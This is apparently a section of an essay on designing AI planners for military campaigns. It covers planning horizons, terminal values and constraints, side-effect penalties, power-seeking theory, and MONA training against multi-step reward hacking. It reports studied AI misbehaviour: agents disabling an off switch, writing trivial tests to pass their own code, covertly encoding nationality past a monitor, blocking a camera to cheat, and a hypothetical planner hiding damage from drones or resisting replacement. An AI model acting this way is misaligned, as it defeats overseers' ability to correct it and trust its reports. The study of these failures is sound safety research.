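A planner that keeps replanning needs only its next decision to be right. Several researchers have therefore tried to find the best first decision of an endless problem without solving the rest of it. *Mitigating End Effects in the Dynamic Vehicle Allocation Model* does this for fleets of vehicles, and *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Nonhomogeneous MDPs* does it for problems whose conditions change over time. The aim in both is to find a finite problem whose best first decision is nearly the same as the endless problem's.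 Some problems have a forecast horizon, a length beyond which extending the plan no longer changes the first decision. Walker cautions that a finite forecast horizon is not guaranteed in general.

A staff can turn this into a practical test without any of the theory:

1. Run the planner with its usual horizon and record the first day's orders.
2. Double the horizon, change nothing else and run it again.
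3. Compare only the first day's orders, since later ones will differ anyway.
4. Keep doubling for as long as the model's forecasts mean anything.
5. Repeat with the lowest and highest terminal values that informed people would defend.

If the first orders change, they depend on the choice of horizon or terminal value, and a person should review that choice. The test also works for a language model if the staff changes the period named in the prompt, although they would need to run each version several times to separate the effect from random variation.

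Doubling the horizon once isn't enough. In the air campaign, the first order is wrong with a five-day horizon and stays the same with a ten-day one. Only a horizon longer than ten days corrects it. With Plans A and B, scoring over 30 or 60 days ranks the same plan first, while scoring over 120 days ranks the other first. The staff also has to repeat the test each morning, because a planner with a fixed end date shows no sign of the dam breach until the last day. Extending the horizon by a week on that day would remove the breach from the orders. An objective that counts only combat can pass the test every time, because nothing in the added years could change the score.

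### Where a postwar value could come from

All these methods need an estimate of what will follow from different endings. This is feasible for physical damage. Engineers know how long a transformer takes to replace and how many people depend on a pumping station. Storms and earthquakes also cut off water and power, so the evidence isn't limited to wars. A designer could multiply the number of people affected by the expected days without service to get a usable first version of φ for most of a city's infrastructure.

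Political outcomes are much harder to value. Suppose a researcher finds thirty comparable wars and describes the situation at each ceasefire by twenty features, such as the number of armed groups or the condition of the courts. That leaves one and a half wars per feature, too few to tell which features matter. The planner may also create situations that no past war produced, such as an intact army with no commanders. A planner that searches for the highest value will tend to choose endings that the estimates overrate. A designer can reduce this problem by using the low end of each estimate's range, or by giving no credit for situations unlike any in the historical record.

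People who can't agree on a value for the later harm can sometimes agree on whether it exceeds a threshold. For Plans A and B, a staff could calculate that the choice changes when about 9% of the estimated later harm is counted. Leaders who disagreed about whether the harm was half or twice the estimate would still choose Plan B. This seems the most promising way to use a terminal value when evidence is scarce, but it works only for comparing a few plans that people can examine. A planner searching through millions of plans needs a number for each ending.

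Another obstacle is that war offers few chances to correct the value by trial and error. A factory that undervalues its stock runs out of goods and can raise the value the next month. A government learns only years later whether it misjudged the value of a peace, and the next war will differ in ways that make the correction hard to apply. The linear programs of Grinold and Walker don't require trials, but they do require a model that is already accurate.

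An enemy can exploit a terminal value if it works out what the planner is protecting. If each power station is worth 50 points, the enemy can put an air-defence battery next to one, and the planner will leave the battery alone unless destroying it is worth more than 50 points. That may be the right decision, but the enemy can then shelter its most useful weapons there. The planner can also exploit the value. If it earns points for every pump running on day 60, it can connect them all that morning and burn the last of the fuel. To prevent this, the score would have to include fuel, spare parts and staff as well as the pumps.

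Somebody also has to decide how many aircraft a power station is worth. Taylor ends his artillery study by stressing the human judgement needed to value the forces left after a battle. Valuing a postwar situation takes more judgement, because it also includes courts, militias and the claims of people on the other side. An explicit number at least lets a minister see the exchange rate and object to it, which is harder when the rate is only implied by a discount factor of 0.95. The minister can change the number during the war, but by then the planner will already have used up whatever the old number undervalued. If nobody can defend a figure, the designer can still require every plan to leave certain minimum conditions in place.

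## Limits on damage that do not require a forecast of the peace

A terminal value assigns a value to whatever the planner leaves behind. A *terminal constraint* instead excludes any plan that would not preserve stated conditions, such as forty working water pumps, power for the hospitals and a city administration that can pay its staff. The designer has to decide what must survive the war, but doesn't have to estimate what it will be worth afterwards. Researchers have also developed penalties that lower an agent's score when its actions reduce the options that remain.

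### A minimum and a price

To add a constraint to the backward induction, the designer sets V₃₀(M, W) to 0 if at least forty pumps are working and to −∞ if not. No combat advantage can offset −∞, so the planner discards every plan that ends with fewer than forty working pumps. If the designer used a finite penalty for lost pumps instead, a large enough combat advantage could outweigh it.

The five strikes on a power network from an earlier example show the difference. They add 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 points of combat advantage, and each now destroys one of five substations. One planner loses 1.5 points for each substation it destroys, another must leave two substations working, and a third is subject to both rules. The table shows how many strikes each planner makes.

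| Combat advantage of the strikes | Price of 1.5 | Minimum of two substations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the original figures | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Original figures | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ten times the original figures | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Under a penalty, the damage still grows as the military stakes rise, while the minimum limits it to three substations. But in the first row, the planner with only a minimum destroys three substations for a total advantage of 0.6 points.

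Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues write in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that constraints work well if the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for example, a constraint stopped a simulated cleaning agent from hiding dirt, though the test used only one layout. Krakovna and colleagues find constraints too inflexible for general use. A constraint against making the starting state unreachable would forbid an agent to make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs.

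A terminal constraint applies only on the last day, so the planner may disable every pump on day 5 if its engineers can restart forty by day 30. The city goes without water in between. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the constraint every day.

The enemy can also make the constraint impossible to meet. If it destroys twenty-one of the city's sixty pumps and nobody can repair them in time, every plan scores −∞, so the planner can't rank them. The designer could count only the damage the planner causes, but that requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

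### Plans that stop just short of the minimum

If the city starts with sixty pumps and the minimum is forty, the final score is the same whether forty pumps are working or all sixty, so the planner will give up twenty pumps for any combat advantage, however small. A planner with an incomplete objective tends to reduce whatever the objective omits to the lowest possible level, and a constraint only raises that level.

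The planner can also meet the minimum in ways that help the city very little. All forty pumps might be in one district or depend on one substation.

Forecasting errors make this worse. Suppose forecasts of the number of working pumps have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five. A plan that aims for the minimum of forty will miss it about half the time. To be 95% sure of forty, the designer has to require a forecast of about forty-eight, and the planner will then aim for that number. The margin should be even larger, because a planner that searches through many plans tends to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic.

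Adding a penalty for damage, as in the last column of the table, gives the planner a reason to stop before it reaches the limit. The penalty can be fairly rough, because if it is too low, the limit still applies.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more general penalty, relative reachability, which compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline state. Let reach(x, y) be the highest average of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. If s is the current state, b is the baseline and there are n possible states, then

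penalty = (1/n) × the sum over all states y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

The agent's score at each step is its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a number that the designer sets.

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box aside or take a shorter route that pushes it into a corner for good. Neither move lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the older measure penalised both equally and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box aside, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

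The size of the penalty depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a city has ten substations that nobody can repair, γ is 1 and the baseline has all ten working. If the state lists which substations work, there are 1,024 states. Destroying the first substation makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, while destroying the tenth adds only about 0.001. If the state records only how many substations work, there are eleven states and each loss adds about 0.09. Neither version fits a real city, where losing the last substation does the most harm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which requires someone to choose the weights.

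### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. In their method, attainable utility preservation, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return that the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

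where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that breaking things tends to affect many goals at once, probably including the ones that the designer forgot. In one grid world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown greatly changes the auxiliary values. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off switch, while one with the full penalty and a perfect model left it alone. In a war, repairing a bridge also changes what can be achieved, so the penalty discourages repairs too.

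The penalty can also discourage the agent from finishing. When an episode ends, the agent can no longer earn reward for its auxiliary goals, so their values fall to zero and the penalty reaches λ. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, finishing is worth 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. If "combat has ceased" is a terminal state, the same formula would penalise a planner for ending the war. To avoid this, the designer would have to calculate the auxiliary values in a simulated aftermath.

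Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agent's side effects were 28% of an ordinary agent's in the easiest task, 39% in one where new cells appeared at random, 63% in a third and about 75% in a fourth. It matched or beat the ordinary agent's reward in all but the third task. When the researchers raised λ too far, the agent stopped moving.

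### Rewarding an agent for leaving later tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. At the end of an episode, the agent receives an extra reward:

β × the sum over tasks i of F(i) × the average of γ^N(i)

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and N(i) is the number of steps task i would take from the state the agent leaves behind. The agent also receives 1 − γ times this reward at every earlier step, because the method treats discounting as a chance of ending at each step. The extra reward at the end is a terminal value, but it depends on what people could do next rather than on a forecast of what they will do.

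Suppose a later task is to restore water to a district, and γ is 0.99 per day. If the task would take 10 days with the pumps intact and 200 without them, it contributes 0.90 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, before multiplying by F and β. A plan that destroys the pumps therefore loses most of the reward for this task, even if the district never asks for water.

In their tests, each possible state counted as a task. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode.

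| Extra reward | Vase on the shortest path | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked, but it no longer fit in memory once another box and coin were added to the world. The neural network could handle the larger world but still caused about a third of the side effects.

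Researchers have since adapted some of these tests for language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns the box problem into a database migration, in which replacing the database is the irreversible choice. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. A staff that checked only whether a plan achieved its objective would miss such side effects.

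### What to compare the damage with

All these penalties depend on a baseline. Suppose the city had sixty working pumps before the war and the planner's campaign leaves thirty-five.

| Baseline | Pumps working under it | Loss attributed to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The city before the war | 60 | 25 |
| The planner does nothing and the enemy advances | 30 | 0 |
| The staff's default plan | 50 | 15 |

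A prewar baseline gives the planner a reason to interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the starting state is out of reach, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. In a war, families may flee a city and never return. A planner with the prewar city as its baseline could reduce its penalty by blocking the road out.

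The families would have left anyway, so comparing with inaction from the start removes that incentive, but it can create another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A planner might similarly save a bridge that the enemy had mined, send its troops across and then blow it up.

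Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, simulating the consequences of both so that the method can penalise delayed harm. But once the agent has acted, the expected harm becomes part of the next baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a door to go to a shop, after which the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce it. A planner that withdrew the guards from an arms depot would likewise have no reason to send them back before the looting began. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode, although they had favoured the step-by-step version in an earlier paper. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the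 step-by-step version, so researchers haven't settled the question.

Doing nothing may also be a disastrous default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a penalty relative to inaction would ignore coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, an army that stops giving orders in the middle of a battle may lose the city, so a planner whose actions are compared with that outcome could destroy most of the city without a penalty.

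A default plan that human staff have reviewed seems the best of these choices for a campaign, since it describes something the army might really do. But any faults in the default carry over to the limit, so if the default demolishes every bridge, the planner is allowed to do the same. The choice of default also becomes political, since staff who want more freedom can propose a more destructive one.

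### Whose options, and which ones

The main objection to a general penalty is that armies fight partly to remove the enemy's options. If the planner's state records which enemy batteries and which substations work, and nobody can replace either, relative reachability penalises destroying a battery and destroying a substation equally.

Krakovna and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of making an omelette. A large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. In a war, the size of the reward can't separate the two kinds of damage, because a strike on a power station may bring more combat advantage than a strike on an enemy battery, so the designer has to tell the planner which options to protect.

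The future-tasks method makes this easiest, because the designer can replace the list of all states with a list of civilian tasks. The task "Deliver 500 tonnes of food a day to the northern district" protects roads, bridges, fuel and drivers without naming them, and destroying an artillery battery hardly affects the task. Some conflicts remain, because a bridge that carries food can also carry tanks. The planner may also destroy one of two bridges if the other can carry all the food, which leaves the district dependent on a single crossing.

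Recent work has concentrated on whose options count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued separate goals nearby. They measured *empowerment*, or how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Depending on the conditions, helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts. Measuring which states remain reachable can miss this loss. If foreign engineers decide when a city has water, the state "water is running" remains reachable, but the city council has no control over it.

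Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that adds up people's ability to pursue their goals and gives extra weight to avoiding inequality and risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also adds up each person's ability to achieve each possible goal, across people and over time. Such a total could answer part of the objection, because removing a gun reduces its crew's options but may protect the options of everyone within range. However, calculating it requires a model of how people with different goals would behave, which is hard to get for a country just after a war.

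### What the methods would need in a war

| Method | What its model must predict | Training in the published tests | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal constraint | conditions on the last day | none specific to the method | a minimum for each service |
| Relative reachability | which states can follow which, and how soon | 10,000 episodes per test | β and any weights on states |
| Attainable utility preservation | the best return on each auxiliary goal | 6,000 episodes in grid worlds; 5 to 6 million steps in SafeLife | λ and the auxiliary goals |
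| Future tasks | how long each later task would take | 50,000 to 1 million episodes | β and the list of tasks |

A terminal constraint requires no model of the postwar period, but it also ignores everything that happens then. The other methods require an estimate of what would be possible after the war, which is easier to make than a forecast of what will happen. Such estimates, like terminal values, work better for physical repairs than for political tasks, such as forming a government that the provinces accept.

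The training would have to take place in a simulator. Even there, the proof that the future-tasks method avoids interference covers only worlds without chance. Krakovna and colleagues are unsure how to extend the method outside simulated environments. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust a similar penalty after each observed loss. Their guarantee concerns the average over many decisions, so a single irreversible disaster can still occur.

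None of the tests of the three penalties included an enemy trying to exploit the penalty, and Yang and colleagues' bystanders didn't adapt to the assistant either. A constraint is easier to exploit than a penalty, which protects an enemy battery only until destroying the battery is worth more to the planner than the penalty takes away. If the planner must leave at least two of five substations intact, the last two completely protect anything it can't hit without destroying them, and the enemy can create this situation by destroying the other three. Letting commanders waive the minimum would remove that protection, but the minimum would then no longer guarantee the city anything.

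Choosing β or λ is also a political decision, though an easy one to miss. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest β that still let the agent complete its task (or, with the neural network, earn at least 90% of the full reward). Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent acts effectively. Both rules are sensible for a robot crossing a room, but in a war they would allow any amount of damage that military success required. A minimum is easier for political leaders to judge. A minister can ask why it is forty pumps and not fifty, and inspectors can count the pumps afterwards.

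## Keeping the horizon short and relying on human approval

Most of the remedies discussed so far make a planner count consequences over a longer period, but some AI safety researchers recommend keeping the horizon short for very capable systems. They argue that a long horizon gives an agent reasons to gather resources and resist correction, and that people should consider the long-term consequences instead.

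Suppose a planner earns 3 points for every day it is in charge and nothing after a commander replaces it. It could make itself hard to replace, perhaps by storing the targeting data in a format that no other system can read, but this would lower its score by 50 points. With ten days left, the move would protect at most 30 points, so the planner doesn't make it. If the designer adds a thousand days to the episode so that the score reflects what happens to the city's water pumps, the same move protects about 3,000 points.

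### The case against long horizons

Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state as roughly the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. These symmetries are common where an agent can be shut down.

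A small example shows how the horizon affects whether standing down is optimal. A planner can let a commander stand it down, which leads to one permanent situation, or it can stay in command for a step and then choose among three others. Each situation, including the step in command, gets a random reward between 0 and 1. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, almost all of the return comes from the permanent situation, and each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so standing down is optimal for about a quarter of the reward functions. If γ is 0, the planner compares only the rewards for the next step, and standing down is optimal for half of them. Turner and colleagues find the same even split at γ = 0 in one of their own examples.

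The theorem is about most reward functions, but a designer chooses one and can include a reward for standing down when told to. More power also doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action that leads to less power is optimal twice as often.

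The proofs also concern optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Turner and Tadepalli that extends the tendency to a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives can be switched. But it also cites Turner's argument that trained policies do not optimise reward, and it leaves open whether today's most advanced systems treat being shut down as a loss.

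Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) base a policy proposal on a similar argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. An agent that maximises reward over a long period gains by removing people's power to withhold that reward, if it has the opportunity. The researchers expect tests to miss this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, so they propose that governments ban the development of such agents and control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025) proposes that regulation judge AI agents by how autonomously they act, not by the computing power behind them.

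These arguments hardly apply to the agent in TigerClaw, which can only move units around a map and cannot affect its overseers. They apply better to a capable language-model agent that writes the reports its commanders read and has access to their networks. Extending such an agent's horizon to include the peace after a war could improve its objective but also worsen its incentives.

### How MONA works

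Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that keeps the agent's own horizon short. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way the designer didn't want by combining two or more steps that wouldn't achieve this separately.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal for step i includes everything that follows:

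r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + …

In MONA, it has two terms:

rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the step improves the prospects for what comes later. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer predicts where the step leads and scores it, without seeing what the step actually led to.
3. The algorithm adds this score to the immediate reward.
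4. It adjusts the agent's behaviour at that step using this sum alone, and passes no later reward back to it.

Suppose a campaign planner loses 10 points whenever a drone records damage to a civilian building. On Monday it could send the drone away from a district, losing 1 point for missed reconnaissance, and on Tuesday it could bomb the district unobserved. Ordinary training credits Monday's order with the 10 points saved on Tuesday, so the planner learns to move the drone before bombing. Under MONA, Monday's order receives −1 plus the overseer's score. To discourage the order, the overseer only needs to see no good reason for moving the drone, even if it doesn't detect that the purpose is to hide the damage.

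Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the outcome of its current step and the two rewards for it. One of those rewards is the overseer's score, so the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good.

The overseer's score replaces the next morning's value in backward induction. If the score equals the true value under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The method can therefore produce long-term plans, but it relies on the overseer to judge long-term value.

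A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety. An agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good on its own, and the remaining steps may then fit within its horizon.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model, and had two steps per episode.

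In the coding environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged.

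In the loan environment, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never detected this.

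The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect points for both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the rates in the table from data that Farquhar's team released. This confirms the team's result but is not a full rerun.

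| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | higher score on its own tests, poor results on independent ones | lower score on its own tests, better results on independent ones |
| Loan applications | above 0.4, using nationality | about 0.4, without using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | cheated in 91.5% of episodes, did as intended in 7.7% | cheated in 0.0%, did as intended in 99.9% |

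In another Camera Dropbox test, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that already always cheated, and it stopped cheating. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent gains from cheating, not only how likely it is to discover how to cheat.

Filan (2025) raised a different doubt about the coding result in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote *MONA*. Ten trivial tests are all correct, Filan pointed out, so they should score as well as ten good ones. Lindner replied that the language model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, although it was instructed to judge only correctness, and that his team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks a human reviewer would have a similar rough sense that something was odd. The method therefore needs an overseer who rates the bad step at least slightly lower than the good one.

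The protection weakened when the overseer's score depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result determined the summary's score. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing the score. At one end, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. At the other, the overseer plays out the whole episode and scores the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Prediction markets fall in between, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

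MONA also reduces performance, because an agent trained this way doesn't learn strategies whose value its overseer can't see, even excellent ones. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder. Because of this loss of performance, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

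The researchers testing MONA also tried an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents trained the ordinary way experimented with signalling their limits to each other but never settled on colluding, so the test showed no difference between the methods.

No people acted as overseers in these experiments. Language models scored the steps in two environments, and a policy already known to behave well provided the score in Camera Dropbox. Heath tested a learned model as the overseer. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so the result is little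 evidence that learned overseers are safe or unsafe. It does suggest that building a useful learned overseer is harder than the original results might imply.

### A planner that proposes and people who approve

The overseers would be people who will have to answer for the aftermath of a campaign, such as the officials who will run the city. During training exercises, they would score each step the planner proposes by what they expect it to lead to over the following years. In a real campaign, they could approve or reject the planner's orders before units carry them out.

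In the one-sided air campaign from earlier sections, a planner that counts only the current day's points never attacks enemy aircraft, and it breaches the dam on the first morning to gain 5 points.

Approval can correct both mistakes. Sending an aircraft against the enemy's force gives up 1 point and destroys a tenth of an enemy aircraft, so the planner attacks if the overseers credit each enemy aircraft destroyed with more than 10 points. They need only judge whether that aircraft would otherwise do harm for more than ten days. If they deduct more than 5 points for breaching the dam, the planner leaves it alone on the last day as well as the first. The end of scoring doesn't affect the overseers' estimate, as long as they consider what happens afterward.

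By the same calculation, if the overseers approve everything, they add an equal score to every option, which doesn't change which one is best. The planner therefore goes back to maximising each day's combat points. Careless approval leaves it both unsupervised and with the shortest possible horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. A day's list of three hundred targets, approved as one step, probably fails both tests, because the planner could spread the destruction of a hospital's power supply across several entries that each look harmless. Reviewing one target at a time makes each decision easier, but only if the overseers can see which substations have already been destroyed. Changing the step size doesn't help with the dam, because a single order is enough to breach it.

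### Forecasts, trials and an enemy

MONA requires a forecast of the peace, but human overseers can make it using their own judgment. This removes the need to model a country's politics and lets the overseers consider things that nobody thought to list in advance. Their forecasts can still be wrong. The US planners who expected Iraq's police to stay at their posts would have approved steps that relied on those police, and the AI planner would have learned to propose more such steps.

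A staff could check its judgement by simulating each plan through several years of peace and approving the ones that end well, but approval would then depend on outcomes again. The planner could learn to exploit errors in the simulator, so the staff would have to choose between better forecasts and protection against tricks it doesn't understand. Learning from the results of earlier wars seems safer, because those results don't depend on what the planner is doing now.

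One advantage of the method for war is that people can score a step without waiting years to find out how a peace turned out. But training still takes a great many scores. An official who spent five minutes on each of a million steps would need about 42 years of full-time work. In practice, a model trained on a smaller number of human judgements would have to do most of the scoring, and that arrangement performed poorly in Heath's pilot.

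None of the coding, loan and camera tests included an enemy. An overseer may mistake a feint or a deliberate retreat for an error and mark it down unless the planner can explain it. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its step before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. An opponent could also study which strikes the overseers refuse and hide its weapons accordingly, much as it could exploit a terminal value.

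The overseers score the steps themselves, one at a time, so they can respond to events without anyone rewriting the objective. Their scores still imply an exchange rate between aircraft and power stations, which may vary from day to day or between officials. A minister would find that implied rate harder to inspect than a single published figure.

### When the approver stops at the ceasefire

An overseer can have the same short horizon as the planner. A commander who leaves the aftermath of the war to somebody else, as Franks said he would, would score each step by its effect on the fighting. The plans would then still not account for the peace, even though a human had approved every order.

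An overseer who looks ahead may still be wrong about what follows. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this objection in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner. Suppose a person scores the first paragraph of an AI's book by imagining the finished work. If they imagine a bestseller but miss that it would be propaganda, the score rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan, even though the training has a one-step horizon. In a military campaign, an official might approve arming a militia because they expect it to become a local police force, when its leaders have other plans.

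Choosing overseers who will be responsible for the city in two years should help with the short horizon, though not with the mistaken forecasts. A staff could also test overseers by showing them pairs of plans with identical combat results and very different aftermaths. If an overseer gives both plans the same score, that overseer's approval is no evidence about how the peace will go. The staff could run this test before a war, with little effort and without AI.

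Foreseeing a problem may not be enough if the commander still puts combat first, as McKiernan did in 2003. A separate official who could veto a step might have forced a longer debate, but could also have delayed operations while soldiers were under fire.

### Approval at machine speed

Maven let one US corps do its targeting work with a hundredth of the people. If the number of targets stayed the same and people spent all their time reviewing them, a target that used to get ten minutes of review would get six seconds. The real reduction is smaller because software takes over much of the other work, but a faster planner can also propose more targets. People under that time pressure tend to agree with the planner. One player at the Army War College deferred to Donovan's plan even after the players had found its flaw.

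One response is to review only some steps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) trains an agent to choose between acting and asking, while an overseer chooses between trusting and checking. In its test with language models, the researchers trained both sides on 114 scenarios involving software tools and tested them on 30 others. But a language model played the human overseer, so the experiment can't show whether a tired officer would check the right steps.

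Sorting steps by how long their effects last seems more promising. People would review every order that affects power, water, bridges, weapons handed to militias or guards on arms depots, while the planner could move aircraft between bases without approval. If nobody answers in time, the order doesn't go out. Reviewing only those orders keeps the number of reviews manageable, but someone has to draw up the list, and the planner can still do lasting harm through anything missing from it. The enemy also gains whatever time the reviews take.

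### Who prices the peace

A designer can give the planner a value for the peace and let it plan far ahead, or keep its horizon short and let people judge what the peace is worth.

| | The planner prices the peace | People approve each step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the aftermath | in the objective, before the war | in the overseers' judgement, every day |
| Effect of a wrong forecast | the planner seeks endings that the objective overrates | the planner seeks steps that the overseers overrate |
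| Reason to resist replacement | can grow with the horizon | none from later rewards |
| Plans that nobody understands | possible, whether good or bad | mostly given up |
| Work for people | agreeing on values and testing them | enough qualified reviewers, with time and the power to refuse |

For a planner that can only choose targets from a list, counting postwar outcomes in the objective seems better than keeping the horizon short and relying on human approval, because such a planner has few ways to resist correction and people may be too busy to review its orders properly. The case for a short horizon with human approval gets stronger as the system becomes more capable and gains more ways to influence its supervisors.

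Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent optimises its rewards over the next M steps and the overseer scores the situation at the end of them. This resembles the rolling horizon described earlier, with people supplying the terminal value. In the air campaign, the overseers would set the penalty for each surviving enemy aircraft. The planner could then work out the tactics, while people judged only the resulting situation.

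A longer window generally makes the agent more effective, but it also allows tricks that take more steps. In Camera Dropbox, cheating became more common as the window grew. In a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, a longer window was safe. Military planners wouldn't know how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes, so they would have to make a cautious guess when setting the window.
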